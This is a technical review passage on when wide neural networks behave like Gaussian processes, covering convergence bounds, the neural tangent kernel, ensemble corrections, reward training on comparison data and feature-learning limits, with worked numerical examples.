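In Favaro and colleagues' bound on the convex distance, the constant grows as n^(65/24) with the number of inputs n, so it becomes about 510 times larger with ten times as many inputs. Because the bound shrinks as 1/√H, the width H must then be about 260,000 times larger to keep the bound the same. They call the exponent an artifact of their technique. For smooth activations, their constant also contains the factor λ^(−3/2), which is 1,000 when λ = 0.01.

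**The dimension of the input** affects the bounds for whole functions most. The constant in Wiederhold and colleagues' bound includes a factor of (r + 1)^d for a polynomial of degree r in d variables. With a quadratic activation and ten input variables, this factor is 59,049, and the required width is multiplied by its square, about 3.5 billion. For an image with thousands of pixels, the bound has no practical use.

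Because these are upper bounds, a large value does not show that a network is far from its GP. A more useful test is to simulate a few thousand random networks of the intended size and compare their outputs at typical inputs with draws from the GP.

### Measured distances

Matthews and colleagues ran such a simulation with ReLU networks. They drew ten inputs with four variables each, passed them through 2,000 random networks, and compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the corresponding GP. They repeated each comparison 20 times.

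They measured the distance between the two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, across a class of smooth test functions. They plotted its square, so a fourfold drop in the plotted value means the distance has halved. For scale, they also plotted the discrepancy between two GPs with squared exponential kernels, one with twice the length-scale of the other.

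At every depth Matthews and colleagues tested, the networks approached the GP as they widened. At a given width, deeper networks were further from the GP and converged more slowly. Networks whose layers were wider towards the input or towards the output also converged, as the theorem predicts. The paper presents these distances only as curves, and the values depend on the choice of test functions, so the results don't show how wide a network must be for another problem.

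They also checked whether the remaining differences mattered for Bayesian predictions. Using networks with three hidden layers of 50 units each, they sampled the weights from the posterior by a slow but accurate method and compared the predictions with the GP's. The predictions agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On a four-point classification problem, for instance, the posterior means differed by 0.064 on average, where the targets were about 1 in magnitude.

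The exception was a dataset on the resistance of yacht hulls, which had six input variables, the most of any in the comparison. The network and the GP made different predictions on this dataset, and the network assigned significantly higher probability to the test data than the GP did.

Matthews and colleagues warn against extrapolating to larger problems, which their sampling method could not handle. On a dataset of 100 points, sampling the network took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the GP took seconds.

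## What training does to the equivalence, 2018 to 2025

Neal's theorem and the later error bounds describe networks before training. After training, a wide network's predictions depend on how it was fitted. Bayesian inference over the weights gives the posterior of the GP that the untrained network approaches. Gradient descent on every layer can give a different distribution, which depends on a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

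A small example makes the procedures easy to compare. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases,

f(x) = (1/√H) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

where all the weights vⱼ and wⱼ start as independent standard normal variables. The inputs x and t have length 1 and lie 60 degrees apart. Someone observes the value y at x without noise and wants a prediction at t. At infinite width, the untrained network's outputs at x and t each have variance 0.5, and their correlation is 0.609, the ReLU value found earlier.

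### Bayesian inference over the weights

Bayesian inference gives each setting of the weights a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times ℓ, the likelihood of the data. The posterior average of a quantity h is therefore E[hℓ]/E[ℓ], where E averages over untrained networks. Hron and colleagues assume that ℓ is a bounded, continuous function of the network's outputs at the training inputs. As the network widens, the distribution of those outputs approaches the GP, so both averages approach their values under the GP if h is also bounded and continuous. Their ratio then approaches the GP's posterior average.

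The proof works for any prior limit and for many likelihoods. It covers the comparison likelihood σ(r₁ − r₂) because that function is continuous and lies between 0 and 1. The posterior is Gaussian, however, only if the likelihood is Gaussian too. For posterior means and variances, which are averages of unbounded quantities, Hron and colleagues also require the corresponding prior averages to converge. If the weights depend on one another, the limit can instead be a mixture of Gaussians, as *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* shows for a squared-error likelihood.

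In the example, the GP formula gives a posterior mean of 0.609y at t and a variance of 0.315.

Hron and colleagues checked the theorem on a small dataset. They drew two million random networks at each of four widths and kept each network with a probability equal to its likelihood (scaled to be at most 1), so the kept networks are exact samples from the posterior. With 1,000 units in each of three hidden layers, their mean and variance were indistinguishable from the GP's and clearly different from the NTK prediction. The method kept fewer than one network in 200, which is why it is limited to tiny datasets.

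They also proved that each weight's posterior distribution approaches its prior, so the data change the function without noticeably changing any one weight. This agrees with Neal's remark that hidden units become individually unimportant.

Approximations to the posterior that take less computation can break the equivalence entirely. The popular mean-field variational inference fits a separate distribution to each weight, ignoring dependence between weights. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that with an odd activation and Gaussian noise, the best mean-field approximation makes the same predictions as the prior in the limit of infinite width. For an erf network on inputs 60 degrees apart, the exact posterior mean would be 0.466y, while the mean-field prediction would approach zero. The result doesn't extend to every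 activation, but it means that a Bayesian neural network in practice need not behave like the GP in Hron and colleagues' theorem.

Adding noise to gradient descent is another way to sample the posterior. *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) describes training on the full dataset with Gaussian noise added at every step and a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. If the steps are small and training runs long enough, the weights become draws from the Bayesian posterior. This procedure trains every layer and still approaches the posterior of the original GP.

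### Training only the output weights

Ordinary gradient descent can also produce posterior draws if it leaves the hidden layer alone. Suppose someone freezes the input weights at their random values and trains the output weights to minimize the squared error. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the result. In the example, a very wide network ends at

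f(t) = f₀(t) + 0.609(y − f₀(x))

where f₀ is the function it computed before training. The right-hand side equals 0.609y plus f₀(t) − 0.609f₀(x). Over random starts, this second part is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 0.315. The trained outputs therefore have exactly the distribution of the GP posterior, and each run gives one draw from it.

The method is called "sample-then-optimize". It needs several conditions:

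- The output weights must start as random draws from their prior. If they start at zero, every run ends at the posterior mean and the spread disappears.
- Training must continue until the network fits the data.
- The hidden layer must be wide enough for its random units to reproduce the NNGP kernel.
- If the observations are noisy, each run must add fresh random noise to the labels, and the loss must include a suitable penalty on the weights.

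Rahimi and Recht's random-feature method differs mainly in that its ridge regression gives the posterior mean instead of a random draw.

### Training every layer

When gradient descent changes every layer, the relevant kernel is the NTK, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. To see where it comes from, let θ be the list of all weights and ∇f(x) the list of derivatives of the output f(x) with respect to them. Training lowers the squared error ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². If the steps are very small, the weights change at the rate

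dθ/dτ = −Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where τ is the training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. By the chain rule, the output at any input t then changes at the rate

df(t)/dτ = −Σᵢ Θ(t, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(t, xᵢ) = ∇f(t)·∇f(xᵢ)

The kernel Θ measures how much a correction at one input changes the output at another. This equation holds for a network of any width, but in general Θ changes as the weights change.

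For the one-hidden-layer network, the derivatives with respect to the output weights contribute the average of φ(wⱼ·x)φ(wⱼ·x′) over hidden units, which approaches the NNGP kernel. The input weights contribute x·x′ times the average of vⱼ²φ′(wⱼ·x)φ′(wⱼ·x′), where φ′ is the slope of the activation. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise. The second average therefore approaches the probability that a random unit is active at both inputs, which is 1/2 for identical inputs and 1/3 at 60 degrees. The example has

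Θ(x, x) = 0.5 + 1 × 1/2 = 1

Θ(t, x) = 0.304 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.471

In a wide network, Θ hardly changes during training. Each derivative is of order 1/√H, but there are so many weights that tiny coordinated changes add up to a large change in the output. With 10,000 hidden units and two input variables, the network has 30,000 weights. Moving its output at x by 1 requires a typical weight to change by only 0.006, compared with an initial standard deviation of 1. The network then behaves like its linearization, the straight-line approximation around the starting weights:

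f(t) ≈ f₀(t) + ∇f₀(t)·(θ − θ₀)

This model is linear in the weights but still a curved function of the input.

Because Θ is fixed in the linearized model, the differential equation has an exact solution. Write X for the training inputs, Θ(X, X) for the matrix of kernel values between them, and Θ(t, X) for the row of values between t and X. After training time τ, the output is

f(t) = f₀(t) + Θ(t, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−Θ(X, X)τ)) (y − f₀(X))

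In the example, the matrix is the single number 1. The error at x shrinks as exp(−τ), so training removes 63% of it by τ = 1 and 99% by τ = 5. The output at t approaches f₀(t) + 0.471(y − f₀(x)).

Lee and colleagues proved that the difference between the trained network and its linearization stays of order 1/√H throughout training, with probability close to 1. They assumed squared loss, a small enough learning rate and an NTK matrix with no zero eigenvalue. They also assumed that the activation's slope varies smoothly. This excludes ReLU, but their ReLU experiments showed the same behaviour.

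### A Gaussian distribution that is not a posterior

At infinite width, the starting function f₀ is a draw from the NNGP prior. The trained output is a constant plus a linear combination of values of f₀, so it is Gaussian over random starts. Let k be the NNGP kernel and let A(t) = Θ(t, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹. After full training,

mean at t = A(t)y

covariance at t and t′ = k(t, t′) − A(t)k(X, t′) − k(t, X)A(t′)ᵀ + A(t)k(X, X)A(t′)ᵀ

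The example gives a mean of 0.471y and a variance of 0.5 − 2 × 0.471 × 0.304 + 0.471² × 0.5 = 0.324.

The functions at initialization have covariance k, but training corrects them using a different kernel, Θ. Bayesian conditioning uses k for both. For functions drawn from the NNGP prior, the variance at t is smallest when the correction there is 0.609 times the error at x. Training every layer makes a correction of 0.471 times the error, which leaves slightly more variance.

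Using a different GP prior cannot fix the mismatch. To reproduce the trained means for all unit-length inputs, that prior would need correlations of 0.471 at 60 degrees and 0.159 at 90 degrees. After one exact observation, the variance would then be 0.778 of its prior value at 60 degrees and 0.975 at 90 degrees. The trained networks have variances of 0.324 and 0.462 at those angles. Matching them would require a prior variance of 0.417 at 60 degrees and 0.474 at 90 degrees, so no single prior matches both. Lee and colleagues conclude more generally that gradient descent "does not generate samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model". The exception is a network whose two kernels are multiples of each other, such as one with linear units and no biases.

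The two methods can rank inputs differently. If y is positive, the NNGP posterior mean is 0.109y for an input 120 degrees from x and 0 for one at 180 degrees, so the first input ranks higher. The average predictions of the fully trained networks are −0.029y and 0, which reverses the ranking. The choice of fitting procedure can therefore affect a system that uses only the ranking of rewards.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that a fixed kernel also prevents the network from learning features.

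### The effect of the learning rates

The figure of 0.471 depends on the NTK parameterization, which puts the factor 1/√H outside the weights, as in the formula above. Ordinary software omits this factor and gives the output weights an initial variance of 1/H instead. The initial network function has the same distribution in both cases, but without the factor its derivatives with respect to the output weights are √H times larger.

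*A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) shows that if every weight then has the same learning rate, gradient descent does not train the first layer or the biases in the infinite-width limit. In a network with one hidden layer, only the output weights are trained, so the trained network is a draw from the NNGP posterior after all. In the example, the linearized prediction from y is 0.584y with 10 hidden units and 0.609y with 1,000.

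Recovering the NTK result in this convention requires different learning rates for different layers. With several hidden layers, the weights between them also contribute in the limit, and the two kernels differ even with a single learning rate. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, so neither calculation applies to them directly. The architecture and initial weights of a reward network therefore don't determine which GP, if any, its predictions match.

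### One network, and an ensemble of networks

These means and variances describe many networks trained from different random starts, whereas a single run gives one draw and no variance. Suppose the training target at x is y = 2 and all layers follow the NTK. A network that starts with outputs of 0.3 at x and −0.5 at t ends with an output of 0.30 at t. If it starts with −0.2 at x and 0.4 at t, it ends with 1.44 at t. The average output at t over all random starts is 0.94, and the NNGP posterior mean there is 1.22.

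Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues remove the dependence on initialization. They observe that a single trained network equals the posterior mean of a GP whose kernel is the NTK and whose prior mean is the network's starting function. They therefore subtract the starting function from the output throughout training and add whatever prior mean the user wants. With a prior mean of zero, a single run of this "shifted network" gives 0.471y. They also prove that a penalty of ½β times the squared distance of the weights from their starting values acts like observation noise of variance β. With β = 1, the prediction in the example falls to 0.471y/(1 + 1) = 0.236y.

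The shifted network therefore satisfies claim (b), that a trained network predicts what a GP would predict, provided the GP has the NTK as its kernel and the loss is squared error. It doesn't supply error bars, because in the wide limit every training run gives the same predictions.

An ensemble keeps the random starts and uses the spread between networks as a measure of uncertainty. With ten networks in the example, their average has a standard error of 0.18, and the estimated variance has a relative standard error of about 47%. Adding networks makes both estimates more precise, but the estimated variance converges to 0.324, which is not a posterior variance.

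He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, corrected this by adding the missing variation. The starting function has kernel k, while training follows Θ. The difference Θ − k is the contribution of all the weights before the output layer. Their method does the following for each network:

1. Draw a second, independent set of weights and set its output-layer weights to zero.
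2. Take the inner product of this list with ∇f₀(x). In a wide network, the result is a random function with kernel Θ − k, independent of f₀.
3. Add that function to the network's output and keep it fixed while training the network's own weights.

The sum now starts as a draw from a GP with kernel Θ, so the same kernel determines both how the starting functions vary and how training corrects them. Each fully trained network is a draw from the posterior of that GP.

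| Procedure in the example | Mean at t | Variance at t |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference, or training only the output weights | 0.609y | 0.315 |
| Training every layer from random starts | 0.471y | 0.324 |
| Training every layer with the added random function | 0.471y | 0.778 |
| Training a shifted network | 0.471y | 0 |

Much of the increase from 0.324 to 0.778 comes from a larger prior variance, 1 instead of 0.5. He and colleagues proved that the corrected variance is never smaller than that of an ordinary ensemble, which in turn is never smaller than the NNGP posterior variance. They call the corrected ensemble more conservative, but whether conservative predictions are more accurate depends on the problem.

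In their experiments on a one-dimensional problem with 20 training points in two clusters, only the corrected ensemble matched the exact posterior variance, and the other methods were overconfident away from the data. On flight delay data, the corrected ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones when the test data resembled the training data, but better on flights from later in the year.

He and colleagues also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters, counting every prediction on a letter as wrong. Among predictions with confidence above 0.6, ten corrected networks had an error more than 15% lower than the alternatives, but their error on digits alone was about 0.2% higher. The same kind of test on a harder pair of image datasets showed no clear difference. They used squared loss even for classification, and their analysis assumes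 that the networks stay in the kernel regime.

### Width after training

Lee and colleagues trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 images. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the NTK formulas throughout training, and the final distribution differed noticeably from the NNGP posterior. In other experiments, the error of the linear approximation shrank as the networks widened but grew with the size of the dataset. A width large enough for 128 examples may therefore be too small for thousands.

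Their experiments also show that a network's own initial kernel predicts its training better than the infinite-width kernel does. The initial kernel differs randomly from its infinite-width limit by order 1/√H, whereas training changed it by something closer to 1/H.

*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* gives an explicit rate for networks with one hidden layer. In this 2025 paper, Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan bound the distance between the output of a trained network at one test input and the Gaussian distribution that the NTK formulas predict for the same training time. They make these assumptions:

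- All weights start as independent standard normal variables, in the NTK parameterization.
- Training is continuous-time gradient descent on the squared error.
- The NTK matrix of the training inputs has a smallest eigenvalue λ above zero.
- The activation and its slope are both bounded and Lipschitz, as for tanh or a sigmoid.
- The network is wide enough, relative to the data and λ, to satisfy an explicit inequality that contains a constant r ≥ 5.

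With d input variables, the bound on the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is

W₂² ≤ r [ a₁ log H / (λ³Hd) + a₂d(1 + τ⁸) / (λʳH^(r/4)) ]

where a₁ and a₂ do not depend on the width, the number of input variables or the training time. At a fixed training time, the squared distance shrinks at least as fast as log(H)/H, so the distance itself shrinks as √(log(H)/H). Halving this rate from its value at 1,000 hidden units takes about 4,900 units. The paper does not give numerical values for a₁ and a₂, so the theorem does not say which width achieves a given accuracy. The factor 1/λ³ also makes the bound eight times larger when λ halves, as can happen when training inputs are very similar.

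The second term grows with the eighth power of the training time. With r = 5 and 1,000 hidden units, 1 + τ⁸ exceeds H^(r/4) at τ = 3. Choosing r = 40 delays this until about τ = 5,600, but the term then contains the factor 1/λ⁴⁰, about a trillion if λ = 0.5. Mosig García and colleagues conclude that the distance still tends to zero if the training time grows no faster than some power of the width. Their theorem does not cover unlimited training at a fixed width.

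The time term comes from rare starting weights for which the network's own NTK matrix may have an eigenvalue near zero. Lee and colleagues could give a bound for all training times because their result only holds with high probability, so it can exclude these weights. A Wasserstein distance averages over all starting weights, including these. Mosig García and colleagues do not know whether the eighth power is necessary.

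The theorem doesn't cover ReLU because ReLU's output is unbounded and its slope jumps at zero. Mosig García and colleagues still expect the result to hold for ReLU, and say their numerical experiments support this. The theorem also applies to only one test input at a time, but the probability that one item beats another depends on the joint distribution of their rewards.

Their published experiments use sigmoid networks with a single input variable. In one experiment, they trained 100 networks on two data points for 20,000 steps, with 700 hidden units in one case and 1,000 in the other. The training times τ were about 29 and 140, and in both cases the paper plots the networks against the predicted mean and 95% band to show that they agree. The agreement at τ = 140 suggests that the eighth-power term is pessimistic, at least in easy problems.

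In the other experiment, they trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256 on a single data point, up to τ = 10, and compared the outputs with 10,000 draws from the predicted Gaussian. The measured distance between the two fell roughly as a power law in the width. They estimate that with this many samples, the measurement is reliable only up to a width of about 650. These tests support the theorem in the simplest setting, but don't show how wide a network must be for the approximation to hold when training on thousands of images.

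### Comparison data

The theorems on trained networks in this section assume squared error, which gives each training output a finite target. Comparison data provide no such target, because the comparison loss, log(1 + exp(−g)), keeps falling as the reward gap g = r₁ − r₂ grows and never reaches zero.

The NTK equation still applies to this loss, with a different error term. Suppose a judge prefers x to t in the example, and assume that the kernel stays fixed. The gap then grows at the rate

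dg/dτ = κ(1 − σ(g)), with κ = Θ(x, x) + Θ(t, t) − 2Θ(x, t) = 1.058

Starting from g = 0, the solution satisfies g + exp(g) = 1 + κτ, which gives these values:

| Training time τ | Reward gap | Predicted probability that x wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4.63 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 6.96 | 0.9990 |
| 10,000 | 9.27 | 0.9999 |

Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the gap. Bayesian inference with the NNGP prior and the same single judgement gives an expected gap of only 0.18 and a probability of 0.54 that x would win again. The trained network's confidence therefore reflects how long it was trained, not how much evidence the judgement provides.

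The same happens with many comparisons if they are separable, meaning that some reward function the model can represent ranks every recorded pair correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear model is trained on such data without a penalty, its weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. A reward model with fixed features is such a linear model, and its input is the difference between two items' features. Contradictory judgements can keep a gap finite. If three of four judges prefer item 1 and there are no other data, the best-fitting gap is log 3, or 1.10.

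Although the weights grow, their direction converges to the one that separates the data with the largest margin. Soudry and colleagues found that this convergence is very slow, with an error that typically shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of steps. The ranking of items can therefore settle while the rewards keep growing in size. This growth increases the loss on new pairs that are ranked wrongly. For a pair ranked wrongly by two points, doubling all the rewards raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. *From Approximation to Emergence* contrasts this with regression, where the solutions that fit the data are finite and gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest weights.

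Unlimited growth of the gap also makes the fixed kernel inaccurate, because the linear approximation holds only near the starting weights and the weights must eventually move far from them to keep widening the gap. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that with the cross-entropy loss, which has the same form as the comparison loss, a finite network's kernel cannot stay close to the NTK for all training times. However wide the network is, the difference between the two kernels reaches at least λ/(2n²) at some point in training, where n is the number of training examples and λ is again the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix.

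With 100 examples and λ = 1, that lower bound is only 0.00005, so the theorem alone does not prove that predictions change much. The experiments show larger changes. Yu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units on six points with alternating labels, and its outputs kept growing over 10,000 passes through the data. The kernel also drifted from its initial values, as it did in a network of width 500 that they trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits.

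The fixed-kernel approximation can still be accurate early in training. Lee and colleagues found that under the cross-entropy loss, the outputs of wider networks took longer to diverge from those of their linearizations. For any fixed training time, a wide enough network stays close to the kernel prediction, but a network of any given width will move away from it if trained long enough on separable data.

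Penalizing the weights' distance from their starting values would keep the gap finite. For a linearized, shifted network and β = 1, the penalized loss in the example is log(1 + exp(−g)) + g²/(2κ), which is smallest at g = 0.42. This is the most probable gap under a GP prior with the NTK as its kernel, the same kind of estimate that Chu and Ghahramani computed as the first step of their Laplace approximation. However, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' proof that penalized training stays close to the linearization covers only squared error. Even if the result also holds for comparisons, the trained network gives only the peak of the posterior, and the curvature needed for error bars has to be calculated separately.

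## When networks learn features and leave the Gaussian process, 2000 to 2026

The formulas for trained networks assume that the hidden units hardly change during training. Infinite width alone does not guarantee this, because with a different output scale the hidden units change substantially even in an infinitely wide network. In a network of ordinary size, they can also change substantially when there are many training examples per unit. In both cases the network learns features, and no kernel fixed before training describes its predictions.

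### How far the hidden weights move

Take the ReLU network from the earlier example, with unit-length inputs x and t 60 degrees apart. The NTK scaling puts a factor of 1/√H in front of the sum over hidden units. The mean-field scaling uses 1/H instead, and multiplies the learning rate by H to make up for the smaller derivatives:

NTK: f(x) = (1/√H) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), learning rate η

Mean-field: f(x) = (1/H) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), learning rate ηH

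Suppose the output at x is too low by e. One step of gradient descent on the squared error moves the input weights of each unit that is active at x by

NTK: ηevⱼx/√H

Mean-field: ηevⱼx

If η is small, both steps raise the output by nearly the same amount. Each movement is √H times larger under the mean-field scaling, but its effect on the output is scaled down by an extra factor of √H. Yang and Hu (2020) use this comparison in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* to show why only the mean-field scaling changes the hidden features of a very wide network.

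The table gives the root-mean-square distance that an active unit's input weights have moved by the time the output at x has risen by 1.

| Hidden units H | Distance, NTK | Distance, mean-field | Standard deviation of the starting output, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0007 |

With two input variables, a unit's weights typically start at a distance of 1.4 from zero, so moving them by 0.8 changes the unit substantially.

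The predictions change too. Under NTK scaling, the average prediction at t was 0.471y. An infinitely wide mean-field network predicts almost the same multiple when y is small, but 0.490 when y = 1, and the prediction approaches 0.5y as y grows. Large targets turn the hidden units towards x, until the network behaves like a single ReLU unit pointing in that direction. A zero-mean GP with a fixed kernel always predicts a fixed multiple of y, so no such GP matches this network for every y.

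The last column of the table shows that the random starting function, whose distribution Neal's theorem describes, shrinks to zero as a mean-field network widens. Every training run then ends at the same function, so an ensemble of such networks has no spread to use as an error bar. Yang and Hu prove that this holds for every feature-learning limit in the family of scalings they study, and call such limits "incompatible with any Bayesian perspective".

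Yang and Hu studied the family of networks whose initial weights, output factors and learning rate scale as powers of the width. Some choices of these powers make the outputs diverge, and others leave the function unchanged during training. They proved that every other choice leads to either feature learning or training with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof assumes a tanh or smoothed ReLU activation and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width.

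Default software settings lead to the kernel regime as the width H grows. The learning rate has to shrink as 1/H to keep the outputs from diverging, and the hidden features then stay fixed in the limit. Yang and Hu stress that this applies only in the limit, and that networks of ordinary width do learn features with the same settings.

They also propose the maximal update parametrization, which lets every layer learn as fast as it can without making training unstable. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe how engineers use it to tune the learning rate on a small network and carry it over to a large one. A width of about 500 is often enough for the small network. They add that the method doesn't always find the best settings.

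In the kernel limit, a trained network's features are still those of a random network, so training on one task gives it no advantage on a later one. Training an image encoder together with the reward, as Burke and colleagues did, is therefore useful mainly outside this limit.

### Lazy training at any width

A network can also stay in the kernel regime without being wide. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model trains lazily if its initial output is subtracted and the difference is multiplied by a large factor. A tiny change in the weights can then fit the data, so the model's derivatives with respect to the weights barely change during training.

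For a network with one hidden layer and a factor s in front of the sum, they bound the expected departure from lazy training by a constant times

1/√H + 1/(Hs)

With s = 1/√H, both terms shrink as the network widens, but with s = 1/H the second term stays at 1, so the bound no longer implies lazy training. Any factor that shrinks more slowly than 1/H leads to lazy training once the network is wide enough, though the required width may be enormous.

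Chizat and colleagues tested the factors 1/√H and 1/H on data from a "teacher" network with three ReLU units and 100 input variables. As they widened the network trained on this data, its test error became high with 1/√H, the scaling that leads to a kernel, but stayed close to zero with 1/H.

### Many examples for each hidden unit

Hron and colleagues' theorem about the Bayesian posterior assumes that the training set stays fixed as the network widens. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, explain the case where the number of examples n grows in proportion to the width H. The prior penalizes hidden-layer kernels that differ from the NNGP kernel, and this penalty grows with H, while the possible gain in fit grows with n. If n is fixed, the penalty outweighs the gain as H grows, and the kernel does not depend on the labels. If n/H stays constant, the penalty and the gain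 balance at a kernel different from the NNGP kernel.

The calculation is simplest for a linear network with one hidden layer. Given the output weights, its outputs are exactly Gaussian with covariance QC, where Q is the sum of the squared output weights and C is the covariance of a hidden unit's values at the training inputs. Suppose that Q has a prior mean of 1 and that the labels y contain no noise. In a large network, the most probable Q then solves

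Q² + (n/H − 1)Q − (n/H)ρ = 0, with ρ = yᵀC⁻¹y/n

The number ρ compares the size of the labels with what the prior expects. If they agree, ρ is about 1 and so is Q. If the labels are twice as large as expected, ρ = 4 and the kernel grows:

| Examples per hidden unit, n/H | Most probable Q |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.26 |

Multiplying the whole kernel by Q leaves a noise-free posterior mean unchanged but multiplies the standard deviation by √Q. With as many training examples as hidden units, the error bars are 41% wider than those of the original GP. A network with 1,000 hidden units and 50,000 training images has 50 images per hidden unit, so the limit in which width grows while the training set stays fixed may describe it poorly.

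A single number can only rescale the kernel, but a more flexible version of the theory allows each entry of the kernel matrix to change. To a first approximation, the change adds yyᵀ/H to the kernel, where y is the vector of labels and H is the number of hidden units. This raises the covariance between inputs with the same label and lowers it between inputs with opposite labels. Helias and colleagues simulate a linear network with 100 hidden units and 80 examples. With labels of +1 and −1, each covariance changes by only about 0.01, but because the changes all follow the pattern of the labels, together they raise the prior variance along that pattern by 80/100 = 0.8.

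This version approximates the distribution of the kernel matrix. Helias and colleagues justify the approximation when n is much smaller than H, or when the inputs have a fixed, small number of dimensions. Their simulation has 200 input variables and meets neither condition. In that simulation, one coefficient in the exact distribution would be 0.105, but the approximation uses 0.5. They also warn that the random fluctuations left out of the theory can matter for the predictions.

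### Choosing the function and the kernel together

Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, keep the training set fixed and give it more weight as the network widens. They divide the network's output by √H, which turns the usual factor of 1/√H into the mean-field factor 1/H, and they multiply the loss by H. The posterior then concentrates on the function f that minimizes

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ½‖f‖²_κ + I(κ)

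where the minimum is over both f and the hidden layer's kernel κ. The middle term measures how large f is relative to the kernel, and for a single input it equals f²/(2κ). The last term is the cost of an unusual kernel. It comes from large deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink, and is zero for the NNGP kernel.

With linear hidden units, no biases and one training input, κ is a single number and I(κ) = ½(κ − 1 − log κ). The NNGP value is κ = 1, for which the prediction at the training input is 0.5y. Minimizing over κ as well gives these results:

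| Target y | Best κ | Prediction | Prediction with κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.31 | 1.0 |

Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the best kernel differs from the NNGP kernel whenever the labels are not all zero. This is because I(κ) is flat at its minimum, so a small increase in κ raises I(κ) much less than it improves the fit.

A test of the theory used a ReLU network with 128 hidden units and six training points from a step function. At x = 5, outside the training range, samples from the posterior had a mean of 1.936 and a standard deviation of 0.187, compared with 1.879 and 1.977 under the ordinary scaling. The step function equals 1 there, so both means are far too high. The standard deviations differ by a factor of 10.6, close to √128 = 11.3, so most of the apparent gain in certainty comes from the decision to give the data more weight, and 0.187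 is not a better error bar.

### Penalties that no longer act like noise

In the kernel regime, a penalty on the weights' squared distance from their starting values acts like observation noise in a GP. In *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) prove that this no longer holds when the network learns features. Even a vanishingly small penalty then leads to different weights than gradient descent finds without one.

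Their smallest example is the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x with one training point, x = 1 and y = 1, and weights that start at (1, 0). Gradient descent without a penalty follows a curve and ends at about (1.27, 0.79). With a tiny penalty, the weights first approach the same point, then drift slowly to about (1.38, 0.72), which is the point closest to the starting weights that fits the data. Both endpoints give f(x) = x. In a larger network, two sets of weights that fit the same training data can make quite different predictions on other inputs.

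Whittle and colleagues replace the straight-line distance with the length of the shortest path that training could follow. From this they derive a prior on the outputs, which they call a Riemannian Gibbs process. When the features are fixed, it becomes the GP with the NTK as its kernel. They have not shown that the priors for different training sets are consistent with each other, as the definition of a GP requires.

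The shortest path requires too much computation to find, so their practical method penalizes the length of the path that training took. They tested it on two pretrained networks, one that learned to estimate people's ages from photographs and one that learned to predict review scores from text. Strong penalties on the straight-line distance sharply increased the test error, while the new penalty increased it only mildly. With weak penalties and early stopping, all the methods did about equally well. The experiments compare only test errors, so they do not show whether the new prior gives useful error bars.

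### Targets that favour networks

Researchers knew before the NTK that a finite network can learn some functions from far fewer examples than its GP. In *Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks* (2000), Winther compared two Bayesian models on data from a teacher network with d inputs and K hidden units. One was a network the same size as the teacher, and the other was the GP that such a network approaches at infinite width.

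Both models learned the linear part of the teacher from about the same number of examples. The GP needed on the order of dˢ examples to learn an interaction between s inputs. The network learned all the remaining structure at once, when the number of examples reached the order of its dK weights and each hidden unit came to match a different unit of the teacher. For the simulation, with d = 30 and K = 5, Winther predicted this transition at 2.51dK, or about 377 examples. The curves for the two models coincide up to that point. The next interactions in the teacher involve three inputs, so the GP would need on the order of 27,000 examples to learn them.

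Winther concluded, against Neal, that limiting a network's size can help even in Bayesian learning. The infinite network can represent the teacher, but its prior gives such functions a vanishing probability. The comparison favours the finite network, which had the right number of units and the right prior. Winther's theory and learning algorithm were also approximate, and the algorithm found the better solution only with an extra simplification.

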